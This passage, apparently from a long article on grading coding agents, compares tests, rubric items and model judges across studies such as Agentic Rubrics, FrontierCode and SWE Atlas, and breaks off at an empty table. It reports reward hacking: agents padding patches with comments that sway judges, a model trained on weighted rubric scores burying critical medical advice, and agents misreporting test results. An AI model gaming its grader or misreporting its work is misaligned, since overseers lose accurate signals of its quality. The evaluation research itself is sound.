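How code is presented can also influence a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) examines six possible influences, including comments that imply an expert wrote the code, comments that imply a beginner did, and variable names replaced with random letters. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests for similar effects by adding a citation of an official style guide, a confident comment or a long justification to one of two solutions. These additions do not change what the code does, so a judge of correctness should ignore them. Gerek and colleagues cite a study by Crupi and colleagues (2025) in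 which even the strongest judge reversed correct verdicts after rewrites that preserved the code's behavior. An agent in training could learn to exploit such weaknesses by adding comments that win favorable verdicts.

### Can a model write the items?

Experts take a long time to write good rubric items. Staff-level engineers wrote the 1,287 items for the 60 tasks in sudo L7, but training an agent requires thousands of tasks, so developers would like a model to write the items too.

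*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately model judges chose the better of two responses when they used either rubric items they had written themselves or items written by human experts. With everything else the same, the judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human items. The benchmark has 1,147 pairs, about a quarter of them in coding, and the researchers selected many in which the worse response looked more impressive. The models were good at checking explicit instructions but much worse at working out the unstated requirements that experts considered important.

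The models in that experiment wrote their items from the instruction alone. In software, many of the unstated requirements are in the codebase, which an agent can explore before writing items. *Agentic Rubrics*, a study by Scale AI, uses this approach.

First, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the description of a bug and a copy of the codebase from before the fix. It searches for the relevant code, reads how other parts use it, and writes a file of items in four groups. They cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the description, the integrity of the codebase (for example, whether the patch weakens existing tests), and how the code should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight of 1 for nice to have, 2 for important or 3 for essential. GPT-5 then reads each candidate patch and gives every item a 1 or a 0, without running any code. The score is the share of the total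 weight that the patch earns:

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of item $i$ and $s_i$ is the verdict on it. A patch that meets two essential items and fails one important item scores 6/8, or 0.75.

To test the method, the researchers had two small Qwen models make 16 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used the rubric scores to select one patch per task, then checked it with the benchmark's hidden tests. They did the same with several rival methods. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

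| How the patch was selected | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| A model's overall judgment of the patch | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric items written by an agent | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect selection using the hidden tests | 51.4 | 65.6 |

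The rubric did better than every other method compared and closed more than half of the gap between random and perfect selection. It cost about $0.29 per task for 16 patches, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests. This does not show that rubrics are better than tests in general, because the agent wrote these tests with limited effort. Combining the tests with the rubric worked better than using either alone.

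Sonnet 4.5 wrote better rubric items when it explored the codebase first. When it wrote them from the task description alone, the share of solved tasks fell by 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and by 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. For one task, it wrote from the description that a patch should change the "implementation file that contains HTML generation logic". After exploring the code, it named the class and the file. A judge can check the specific version more easily, but a patch that fixes the bug in another class would fail it.

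The choice of model to write the rubric items mattered more than the choice of judge. With items from the best models, the selected Qwen3-Coder patches solved about 54% of the tasks. Items from weaker models lowered this to 43–45%, not far above random selection. Changing the judge from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 at high effort raised the share of tasks solved only from 52.6% to 55.0%, a difference about the size of the stated uncertainty.

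The study also examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed the failed items from 100 tasks, with the hidden tests and the original fix as a reference, and classified 54% as useful, mostly because the patch had missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included items that required one particular solution, repeated another item or contradicted the task. Because GPT-5 had also been the judge, this is weaker evidence than a human review.

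In one useful case from Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure that contained a small inset chart crashed the program. A patch stopped the crash by reporting the inset's size as zero, and it passed the tests. Several rubric items required the inset to keep its correct size and position. The patch did not meet this requirement, because the layout now ignored the inset and the saved figure came out wrong.

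Gerek and colleagues at Faros AI, which sells engineering tools, adapted the method for companies that want to compare agents on their own code. They instruct the rubric writer to produce only items that any correct solution could meet. Items that check for documentation or tests can carry only the lowest weight. The judge does not receive the weights, so they cannot influence its verdicts. A rubric cost about $0.25 per task, and each verdict on a patch cost about half a cent.

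They scored 7,291 patches from 15 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that the rubric scores a patch that passed the hidden tests above one that failed them on the same task. Random scoring would give 0.5, and the rubrics averaged 0.826. On 27% of tasks the rubric put every passing patch above every failing one, but on 9% it did no better than chance. Integrity items barely separated passing from failing patches, with an AUROC of 0.583, because a patch can leave the rest of the codebase intact without fixing the bug.

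Despite the new instructions, some items still seem to favor the original solution. The AUROC was 0.872 for passing patches that resembled the original fix and 0.763 for those written differently. The original fixes had an average score of only 0.814, and 9.4% of them scored below 0.5. Gerek and colleagues cannot tell whether the items required too much, the fixes had real shortcomings, or the judge was wrong.

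When the judge graded the same patch five times with the same rubric items, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.020. When the agent wrote a new rubric each time, the standard deviation was 0.081, about four times as large. Together with the results from *Agentic Rubrics* and *RubricBench*, this suggests that developers who use a good judge should put more of their effort into the items. It also means that they can safely compare two patches only if the judge used the same rubric for both.

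### When the answer key is wrong

*Agentic Rubrics* and the Faros AI study both check rubric scores against the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified, some of which are faulty. When a test gives the wrong result, a rubric score that correctly differs from it makes the rubric look less reliable, and a score that matches it makes the rubric look more reliable.

The Django date field, where the hidden test accepts only `0-0-0`, shows how this happens. Nine of the 15 agents fixed the crash only by extending the code that already handled other invalid dates. All nine fixes got a perfect rubric score but failed the test. Gerek and colleagues' measure counts these as nine overly lenient scores, although the rubric was probably right.

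In another Django task, the tests were too weak. The request was to stop a model's default sort order from affecting how a database query groups its rows. One patch also removed the effect of sort orders that a user had explicitly chosen, but it passed because the tests covered only the default order. A rubric item caught the mistake, and the patch scored 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the original fix. The patch deserved a low score, but most of the gap came from other items. Some required the original method, and on others the judge overlooked behavior that the patch had preserved.

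Faults in the tests can also affect how the rubrics are written. Gerek and colleagues improved their instructions to the rubric writer with an automated search that used test results as feedback, so the search could have favored items that reproduce the tests' mistakes. The AUROC was 0.838 on the 415 tasks that the search had not used, which shows that the instructions work on new tasks. This result does not rule out the problem, because those tasks come from the same benchmark and their tests may have similar faults.

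Another of their results relies less on individual test verdicts. Ranking the 15 agents by the average rubric score of only their failed patches gave almost the same order as ranking them by share of tasks solved, with a rank correlation of 0.968. The tests give all failed patches the same result, so the rubric scores must reflect some other difference between the agents. That difference could be real progress on the task, but stronger agents might also write wrong patches that look more convincing to a judge.

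Human labels avoid the faulty tests, but in RuVerBench and the sudo L7 study people judged only whether an attempt met a given item. Neither study measured how often a rubric leaves out an important requirement. Gerek and colleagues propose that experts list a task's requirements without seeing the model's items, because a review of existing items cannot reveal what is missing. They also suggest having people rank several patches for the same task, which would check the rubric scores without the hidden tests.

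## Which requirements suit tests, and which suit rubric items?

Tests suit requirements that a program can check by running the code, such as whether a function returns the right value or an old feature still works. Rubric items suit requirements that someone has to judge by reading, such as whether new code fits the design of the existing codebase. Many requirements need both. For example, if documentation must be kept up to date, a program can run the examples in it, but only a reader can tell whether the text explains the change.

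Two 2026 benchmarks, FrontierCode and SWE Atlas, use this division. Their designers decided whether a program or a model judge would check each requirement, and whether an attempt that misses it can still pass.

### Six ways to check one patch

Cognition released FrontierCode in June 2026 to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch. METR's maintainer study had found this to be a much stricter standard than passing the tests. More than 20 open-source maintainers built FrontierCode's 150 tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

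One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix `warning:` and prints to standard error, even when the user has not set the `--verbose` option. It then has to use this function for every warning in the codebase. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on formatting, compiling and testing.

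Lu and colleagues check behavior mainly with ordinary hidden tests. The grader copies test files into the codebase, runs them, and removes them. The patch must pass them all. For this task, a test could run the program without `--verbose` and look for the warning on standard error.

The grader can also run a shell command, which passes if it finishes without reporting an error. Lu and colleagues use commands to check the project's build, formatting and style, and to find damage to existing behavior. Under the jsonschema guidelines, for example, contributors run `make` and confirm that it changes no files, because any change means the code was badly formatted. A command gives the same result on such a check every time, but a judge reading the patch might not.

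Agents write tests too, and the grader checks these by running them on the original code, where they must fail. A test that passes on the unfixed code cannot be detecting the problem. Lu and colleagues call this a reverse-classical check. It is most informative for bug fixes, where the old code runs but gives the wrong result. When the agent adds a new function, a test can fail on the old code simply because the function is missing. For example, a test that calls `LOG_WARNING()` will not compile there, whatever it was meant to verify. The grader also has to run the tests on the finished patch, because a test that always fails would satisfy the reverse check.

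Open-ended tasks have the same naming problem as the pyreverse task, whose hidden tests import a function name that the request never mentions. Cognition addresses this with mutagent, a tool that uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the submitted code, until they are compatible. On the pyreverse task, it could replace `get_annotation` in the tests with the name that the agent had chosen. The tests would then run as usual to determine whether the diagram was right.

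These adapted tests combine a judge's flexibility with a verdict from running code, but the model can make mistakes while editing. If it changes an expected value along with a name, a wrong patch can pass. If it repairs a bug while adapting the submitted code, the grader tests the repaired code instead of the submission. Lu and colleagues describe the edits as surgical but give no error rate. An error rate would be useful because some wrong patches passed when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen tests.

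Other checks limit the scope of the patch. The task's author can list files that the agent may change, must leave alone or must delete, and can cap the number of files and lines that change. A program can verify all of this from the patch. When the limit applies to part of a file, such as one function, a model decides whether the patch stays inside it. Scope limits catch agents that reformat unrelated files, but they can also reject a sound solution that is longer than the author expected.

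To grade code quality, a model reads the patch and a written instruction, then gives the patch a score that must reach a set threshold. Lu and colleagues use this method to assess readability, adherence to a programming language's usual style, and use of a preferred architecture.

### A design fault that no output test can find

The maintainers mark each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. A criterion is blocking if failing it would stop them from merging the patch. An attempt that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and one that meets them all gets a weighted share of the points for all the criteria it meets. Style, type safety and readability are usually non-blocking, while correctness, performance and scope can be blocking.

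A point of design can be blocking as well. Some warnings in jsonschema run over several lines, and the maintainer requires the agent to send the whole message through `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line that way, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only on old files.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the program's output gives the same result for the good version and the bad one. But if a maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first line of each message will go there and the rest will stay on the screen.

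A simple text search could find this exact pattern, but it would miss the same mistake if an agent printed the later lines through another function. A judge can recognize the mistake whichever function the agent uses.

It is less clear that the fault should reduce the score to zero. The request to use the function for every warning arguably covers the later lines, though it does not mention multi-line messages. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and corrected those lines afterward. METR's maintainers rejected some human-written patches that their own projects had already merged, so whether a patch is "mergeable" depends partly on the reviewer.

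### Attacking the grader before using it

Lu and colleagues find tests easier to improve than rubric items. A solution is either correct or incorrect, so the designers can decide whether an attempt is correct and tighten the tests if the tests gave the wrong result. Two correct solutions can deserve different rubric scores, so to improve rubric items the designers have to compare several solutions to the same task and confirm that the better ones score higher.

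A FrontierCode task's author first reviews every criterion and writes down the reason for it. The author then acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further ways to cheat. If either succeeds, the grader may be giving false passes. The author also checks for false fails by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference one. If the grader rejects it, the criteria are too rigid.

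The author then writes four more solutions, meant to score at different points between 0 and 100%, to test whether the rubric can separate good work from mediocre work as well as from useless work. An experienced reviewer and a Cognition researcher review the result, and most tasks go back to the author several times. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

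This procedure covers only the shortcuts and alternative designs that somebody thought of. It is still stronger than reading the criteria and approving them, because each attack produces an actual patch and score.

Cognition cites an 81% improvement as evidence that the procedure works, but its launch post describes the figure in two ways. The opening summary gives it as a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, while a later passage gives it as 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". Lu and colleagues count both false passes and false fails as misclassifications, and the post does not reconcile the two claims. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from recalculating the figure. SWE-Bench Pro is also a weak comparison, because so many of its tasks are broken.

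### Requirements that the user never stated

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition distinguished ordinary internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution in the next version. An attempt flagged for consulting such a source scores zero, even if the patch is perfect. A grader cannot enforce such a rule from the patch alone, because the evidence is in the trajectory.

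Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. The tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and include security patches and performance improvements.

Many of the stricter criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. They cover unstated conditions for correct behavior that the agent should infer from the request and the codebase. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent finds and fixes both.

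Tests can often check for thoroughness, even when the task doesn't state it as a requirement. Suppose a thorough solution would also fix a second bug that the task doesn't mention. Noticing that bug is the hard part and takes a maintainer's knowledge, but once the task's author has noticed it, a hidden test can trigger it as easily as the first.

Security patches show why the choice between tests and rubric items matters. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious vulnerabilities. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known route to exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Few repairs met this standard. The models often closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the underlying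 cause in place. A grader could test each known route by running an attack, but would need a reader to notice fragile repairs or routes missing from the list.

Performance requirements are easier to check with a program, provided that someone has set a target. Cognition describes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent builds a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. Hidden tests first compare the replacement's answers with the original library's. They then time both on pairs of random networks with 300 nodes each, and the replacement has to be at least 5,000 times faster on average. The request specifies the required behavior and the speed target, so a rubric would add little. If a user had only asked for faster code, the grader's designers would have to choose the inputs and the target themselves.

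Cognition also stopped treating the project's own fix as the right answer in most cases. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Reviewers kept finding rare cases that the merged code handled badly, and an agent used in the audit found a security hole in one of them, which Cognition reported to the maintainers. Tests or rubric items derived directly from the merged code would have carried such mistakes into the grades.

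These are Cognition's results at the release of version 2.0. Each score is the average at the model's best setting, counting every attempt that missed a blocking criterion as zero.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
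| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from about 11 points to about 28. The tasks became larger and the criteria stricter at the same time, so it is unclear from the scores how much each change contributed. In the June results, which are now out of date, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

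Cognition has an interest in these rankings because it trains its own coding models. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presents a model that the company built on Kimi K3, and leads with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1. However, the model fell from third to sixth place among the eight in version 2.0.

### How the mix changes with the kind of work

FrontierCode applies the same set of methods to many kinds of patches, while SWE Atlas, from Scale AI, uses different checks for different kinds of work. In 124 of its 284 tasks, the agent answers a question about a codebase. In another 90 it writes tests for code that already works, and in the remaining 70 it refactors existing code.

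| Work | Checks by running code | Judged checks that decide the result | Judged checks recorded only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase questions | None | Every rubric item | None |
| Test writing | The agent's tests must pass on working code and fail on broken code | An accurate list of the new tests; coverage of the required cases | Location of the tests; project and local conventions |
| Refactoring | Existing tests and new hidden tests | Completion of the restructuring; removal of old code; absence of new faults | Updated documentation and comments |

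An attempt passes only if it meets everything in the middle two columns.

Tests cannot execute a written answer, so the codebase questions are graded entirely with rubric items. The agents still have to run code, because the questions are about what a program does when it runs. In one task, the agent has to explain why SimpleLogin, an email forwarding service, sometimes delivers replies to the wrong user. To match the expert's answer, the agent must show that two contacts can share a reply address, trace several replies to different users, and observe what happens when no contact matches.

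GPT-5.4 started the database, created two contacts with the same address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. It missed a required item because it never tried an address without a match. Gemini 3.1 Pro only read the code and met a third of the items. Both answers failed, although GPT-5.4's would help a developer far more. Its failure depends on the expert's view that a full explanation includes what happens when an address has no match, and no test could confirm or refute that view.

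The leading GPT models fell short mostly by running experiments but leaving part of the question unanswered. The leading Claude models most often failed by explaining the code without evidence from running it, which accounted for 46% of their failed items.

### Breaking the code to test the tests

When an agent writes tests, Raghavendra and colleagues run them twice, first on working code, where they should pass, and then on deliberately broken code, where good tests should fail. The second run catches empty tests, which also pass on working code. To break the code, the task's author replaces the body of the function under test with a stub, a placeholder that does no work and may return a fixed value. Software engineers call this technique mutation testing.

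In a task from paperless-ngx, a program for organizing scanned documents, the technique caught a test that passed on broken code. The function `handle_mail_rule` processes the messages in a mailbox, and the stub replaces its whole body with `return 0`. GPT-5.4 wrote a test using a mailbox whose messages the program had already processed, so the function had nothing to do. The test checked that the function returned 0, that a counter of calls stayed at 0 and that both messages were still there. All three are also true of the stub, so the test passed.

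The expert's tests use cases where the function has to change something. Marking unread messages as read raises the counter from 0 to 2, and deleting messages reduces the mailbox from three messages to one. The stub makes neither change, so the tests fail, as they should.

GPT-5.4's test had some value because it would catch a version of the program that deleted old messages by mistake. But it could not detect that the function had stopped working. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same weakness in many submissions from the best models. These submissions called the right code, but their assertions were too easy to satisfy.

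This check has an advantage over FrontierCode's method of running tests on the original code. The stub keeps the function's name, so the tests can still call it, and whether they pass depends on what they assert about the result. The advantage disappears if the stub simply raises an error, as some in SWE Atlas do, because then almost any test that calls the function will fail. Raghavendra and colleagues call the check coarse because it removes the whole function, whereas real bugs usually affect one case. Breaking the code in smaller ways, like the plausible wrong patches that Yu and colleagues generated, would be a stricter check.

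Even a fine-grained version of the breakage check could not detect that the agent left out a test. In a task from k6, a tool that simulates heavy traffic on a website, the user asks for tests of four situations. An agent that covers only one of them may still write tests that pass on the working code and fail on the stub. The rubric has an item for each situation, so a judge can see that three are missing. Agents in the study passed the rubric roughly 10 to 15 percentage points less often than the breakage check.

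The remaining items for test writing concern the project's conventions, and Raghavendra and colleagues record them without counting them toward the result. All eight models in their comparison met 78–85% of the items on project-wide conventions, such as using the usual testing library, but only 58–69% of those on local habits, such as reusing a helper function from the same folder. A program could check some of these items more cheaply than a judge, since checking a test's folder and naming pattern requires no judgment.

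### Why tests say little about a refactoring

Refactoring shows the largest difference between what tests and rubric items measure. A refactoring is supposed to leave behavior unchanged, so most existing tests should pass both before and after it. If a task had only those tests, an agent that did nothing would pass. The hidden tests in SWE Atlas partly prevent this by checking new functions the user asked for, but they cannot show that the agent removed the old ones.

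If graded on tests alone, every model in the comparison would pass 60–80% of the refactoring tasks. Their rubric pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. When both were required, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 38.6% of attempts and MiniMax M2.5 in 19.5%, with each model using the same simple set of tools. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, so the figures do not describe current agents.

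In another k6 task, the user wanted one new method to replace two old ones, and explicitly asked for the removal of the old `SetMain` method and the data it kept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added the new method but left all the old code in place, so the program had two ways to do the same job. A rubric item about removal catches this, while a test of the new method would not.

Sonnet's patch also contained an error that a reader could easily miss. When a user loads the same code twice, the new method should return the copy it returned the first time. Sonnet's version kept a prepared copy but ran it again on every call. A hidden test that called the method twice with the same address failed in all three of the model's attempts. The grader therefore needed a test for the behavior and a rubric item for the cleanup in this task.

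The lower rubric pass rates probably overstate the faults somewhat. In the example that Raghavendra and colleagues print, most items are mandatory, so a single wrong verdict can fail a good patch. Scale AI also has a commercial interest in making rubrics appear indispensable. But readers can see the leftover code in the k6 task for themselves, and judge error is unlikely to explain all of a gap of up to 40 points.

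Some mandatory rubric items would be better checked by programs. In a third k6 task, the agent moves a feature into a separate package so that other parts of the program can use it. The 14 listed tests exercise the new package. Several of the 18 rubric items require the agent to replace the old calls with new ones and delete the old code, and the tests could pass even if the agent skipped these steps. Another item has the judge decide from the patch whether the change prevents the code from compiling, which a compiler can determine with certainty. The tests will normally fail anyway if the code does not compile, so the item mainly adds a chance that the judge will reject a good patch by mistake.

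A text search could also confirm that the old method is gone, because its name was in the codebase before the agent started. New code is harder to check this way when the user doesn't specify names, because the agent chooses them and they can't be written into the search in advance. The user specified the names in this task, as in 64% of the refactoring tasks, which is why the hidden tests could call the new package.

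For refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, the judge checks whether the agent updated the documentation and comments affected by the change. SWE Atlas records these verdicts but does not count them toward the pass decision, so a patch can pass with comments that describe code that no longer exists. METR's staff treated missing or substandard documentation as a reason that a patch was not ready to merge, so a pass on SWE Atlas is a weaker standard for documentation than theirs.

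The choice also affects how the models compare. Kimi K2.5 met 80% of the documentation items, more than any other model in the comparison, but only 45% of the restructuring items. GPT-5.4 met 58% of the documentation items and 70% of the restructuring items. A developer who cares mostly about documentation would need separate figures for each category, because the overall pass rate doesn't show them.

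### Matching the check to the requirement

Honest reporting is the one requirement in this group that concerns what the agent tells the user. SWE Atlas checks a narrow form of it. Agents that write tests must also submit a list of them, and a judge decides whether the list describes the tests accurately. The grader uses the list to decide which tests to run, so leaving out weak tests would improve an agent's result. Most models do well on this check.

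A closing message such as "all tests pass" is harder to verify from the patch. The grader can rerun the tests to see whether the claim is true now, and search the trajectory to see whether the agent ever ran them. A judge then has to work out what the agent claimed and compare it with those facts. Peng and colleagues found judges somewhat less accurate on items about conduct over a whole trajectory, so it helps to give them the test results so they don't have to reconstruct what happened.

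The table applies the same reasoning to the other requirements. "Program" includes tests and any other check that runs without a judge.

| Requirement | Better source | Why | What the other source can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Program | Running the code shows what it does, including errors that a reader overlooks. | A judge can look for expected behavior that no test covers. A model can adapt tests to names that the agent chose. |
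| Regressions | Program | The project's existing tests already describe much of the behavior to preserve. | A judge can spot a harmful change to a part that has no tests. |
| Performance | Program | Timing the code on fixed inputs and the same machine settles whether it meets a target. | A judge can notice a method that will become slow on larger inputs. |
| Test quality | Both | Running tests on broken code exposes those that detect nothing. | A rubric listing the required cases exposes tests that the agent never wrote. |
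| Scope | Program for files and size | The patch contains the answer, and counting requires no interpretation. | A judge can decide whether an unexpected edit was necessary. |
| Design | Rubric items | Good and bad designs can produce identical output. | A program can find duplicated code or confirm that a known old function is gone. |
| Documentation | Rubric items | Somebody has to read the text to tell whether it is accurate and useful. SWE Atlas records such items for refactoring but does not count them. | A program can run the examples and find broken links. |
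| Honest reporting | Rubric items, with test results as evidence | The judge has to interpret the agent's claims before comparing them with the facts. | A program can rerun the tests and confirm that the files and tests the agent lists exist. |

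## How are test results and rubric verdicts turned into one score?

A mixed grader combines the passes and failures from its tests and judge into a number or a single pass or fail. Designers use several rules for this, and the choice of rule can change which of two attempts ranks higher, even with the same test results and verdicts.

Suppose a task has 10 tests and 6 rubric items of equal weight. Attempt A passes all 10 tests but meets only 2 items. Attempt B passes 9 tests and meets all 6 items. Attempt C passes 6 tests and meets 5 items. In the table, $T$ is the share of tests an attempt passes and $R$ is the share of rubric items it meets.

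| Rule | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $0.7T + 0.3R$ | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Product | $T \times R$ | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Tests as a gate, then the rubric | $R$ if $T = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Every mandatory criterion must pass (here, all 16) | 1 if $T = R = 1$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B scores highest under the first two rules, but only A gets any credit under the gate. C scores higher than A under the product and lower under the sum.

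### Adding the two parts

The general form of the weighted sum is

$$S = wT + (1-w)R$$

where $w$ is the weight of the tests. With $w = 0.7$, each test is worth 0.07 and each rubric item 0.05. B therefore loses 0.07 for its failed test, while A loses 0.20 for its four missed items. The rule assumes that a failed test costs a fixed amount, which good work elsewhere can make up. That is reasonable if the test covers a minor case. If the failed test shows that the program deletes a user's data, 0.93 is far too high.

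The ranking also depends on how much weight the tests get. A ranks above B only if the tests carry more than about 87% of the total, and C ranks above A if they carry less than about 56%.

*ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted average to score whole programs that agents build from a written specification. Tests count for 80%, and a model's code review, which looks for problems such as forbidden libraries and solutions that exploit weak tests, counts for 20%. When both agents used GPT-5, Augment finished just ahead of Cursor, 72.35 to 71.85. Augment had the higher test score (72.13 to 69.26), and Cursor had the higher review score (82.23 to 73.26). Cursor would have finished ahead if tests had counted for less than about 76%. Each agent attempted each problem only once, so the half-point gap may be chance.

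Designers justify their weights in different ways. *Trace2Eval* (2026) gives accuracy 50% of the weight, code quality 35% and user experience 15%, based on experts' judgments of how strongly each quality affects a developer's experience. *Alipay-PIBench* (2026), in which agents add payment features to software, counts each integration or end-to-end check twice as much as a unit test or a model's verdict, because those checks test whether a payment works across the whole system.

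The weights could also be based on how accurate each source is. *SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has agents build video games, and gives 85% of the score to objective checks of the game and 15% to a model that judges its appearance against a rubric. People labeled whether particular behaviors worked in 100 agent-built games. Executable checks reached a balanced accuracy of 92.59% on these labels, compared with 78.41% for a model that watched video of the game. This supports relying on executable checks for behavior, though it does not show that 85% is the right figure. The rubric scores for appearance followed human ratings fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.829.

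A weighted sum also lets points earned on some rubric items make up for points lost on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of this in training, using medical questions instead of code. It reports that a small Qwen model trained on weighted sums improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those in its training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. The model had learned to collect points for easy advice while missing or burying the decision that mattered, such as telling the user to call an ambulance.

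The researchers then put the same items into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it:

$$s_k = \prod_{i \in \text{group } k} v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the answer meets item $i$ and 0 otherwise. This change alone recovered about a third of the loss. A fuller version, which also includes a failure condition that cancels each group's credit, reached 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's score.

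In the worked example, suppose three of the six items concern design and three concern documentation. A meets only two items, so it completes neither group and its rubric score drops from 0.33 to 0. C misses one item and drops from 0.83 to 0.50, while B keeps its full score. Grouping makes sense when the items describe one piece of work that is useless unless complete, but it is harsh when they are separate improvements.

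### Multiplying the parts, or capping the total

Under a product, a low score on either part lowers the total, whatever the other part is:

$$S = T \times R$$

This is why A falls to last place. The rule is based on the assumption that a program has little value if it fails most of its tests or misses most of the rubric, however well it does on the other. But a single failed test lowers B's score by only a tenth.

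To grade bug repair, Chen and colleagues multiply a score for restoring the broken behavior by scores for preserving everything else and for a few validity checks. An agent that changes nothing preserves every working feature but fixes nothing. It would get 0.50 from an equal-weight sum of repair and preservation, but it gets 0 from the product. However, multiplying scores becomes harsher as the number of parts grows. An attempt that scores 0.9 on each of four parts gets only 0.66.

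A cap is another way to stop minor strengths from hiding a serious fault. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks the records of agents' work. It calculates a weighted average and then lowers it, if necessary, to the worst score on any critical check:

$$S = \min\left(\text{lowest critical score},\ \text{weighted average}\right)$$

If $T$ is the only critical score in the worked example, A stays at 0.80, B drops slightly to 0.90 and C drops to 0.60. For its four interface tasks, SWE-Marathon uses the lower of the test score and the judge's score. Under that rule, A would score only 0.33, while B and C would still score 0.90 and 0.60.

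### Requiring some criteria before anything else counts

A gate removes all credit if an attempt fails a required check. With the whole test suite as the gate, the rule is

$$S = G \times R, \qquad G = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of rule for training when tests are available. They warn against weighted sums that let a good score from a less reliable source make up for code that fails when it runs. Posterior-GRPO, one of the methods in their survey, rewards a model's reasoning only if the resulting code passes its tests.

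In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a part out of metal. If a simulation shows the cutting tool colliding with something or gouging the part, the attempt scores 0, however close the simulated part comes to the desired shape. The gate is clearly right here, because a weighted sum could give a high score to instructions that would wreck the machine.

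A gate on all tests is sound only if every test is correct and failing any one makes the work unacceptable. Suppose the test B failed was faulty, like the pyreverse test that required a function name missing from the request. Without that test, A and B both pass all the remaining tests, and their gated scores become 0.33 and 1.00, which reverses their order. Under the weighted sum, B was already ahead and only rises from 0.93 to 1.00. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, so a gate needs much better tests than that benchmark had.

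Even with sound tests, a pass/fail gate does not show how close an attempt came. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) describes a patch for the software platform FlowFuse that passed 128 of 141 checks, but the benchmark counts the task as unresolved.

Designers can also choose which criteria belong to the gate, whether a program or a judge checks them. If $M$ is the set of mandatory criteria, the strictest form gives only a pass or a fail:

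$$P = \prod_{i \in M} v_i$$

Under this rule, the important decision is which tests and items to make mandatory. All three attempts fail if everything is mandatory. If only the tests and the two items that A met are mandatory, A passes and B fails on one test. If everything except the test that B failed is mandatory, B passes and A fails. SWE Atlas uses the pass-or-fail form, while FrontierCode gives a weighted score to attempts that meet every blocking criterion.

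A deduction can have the same effect as a gate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, subtracts 1 from the score for each failed mandatory item and raises any negative result to 0. Because the rubric score never exceeds 1, one failed mandatory item always makes the final score 0.

Changing what a benchmark requires for success can reverse a real ranking of models. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) gives two success rates for each of four models. The "tasteful" rate includes the judge's score for taste and the rubric's design preferences, which the basic rate leaves out.

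| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate |
|---|---|---|
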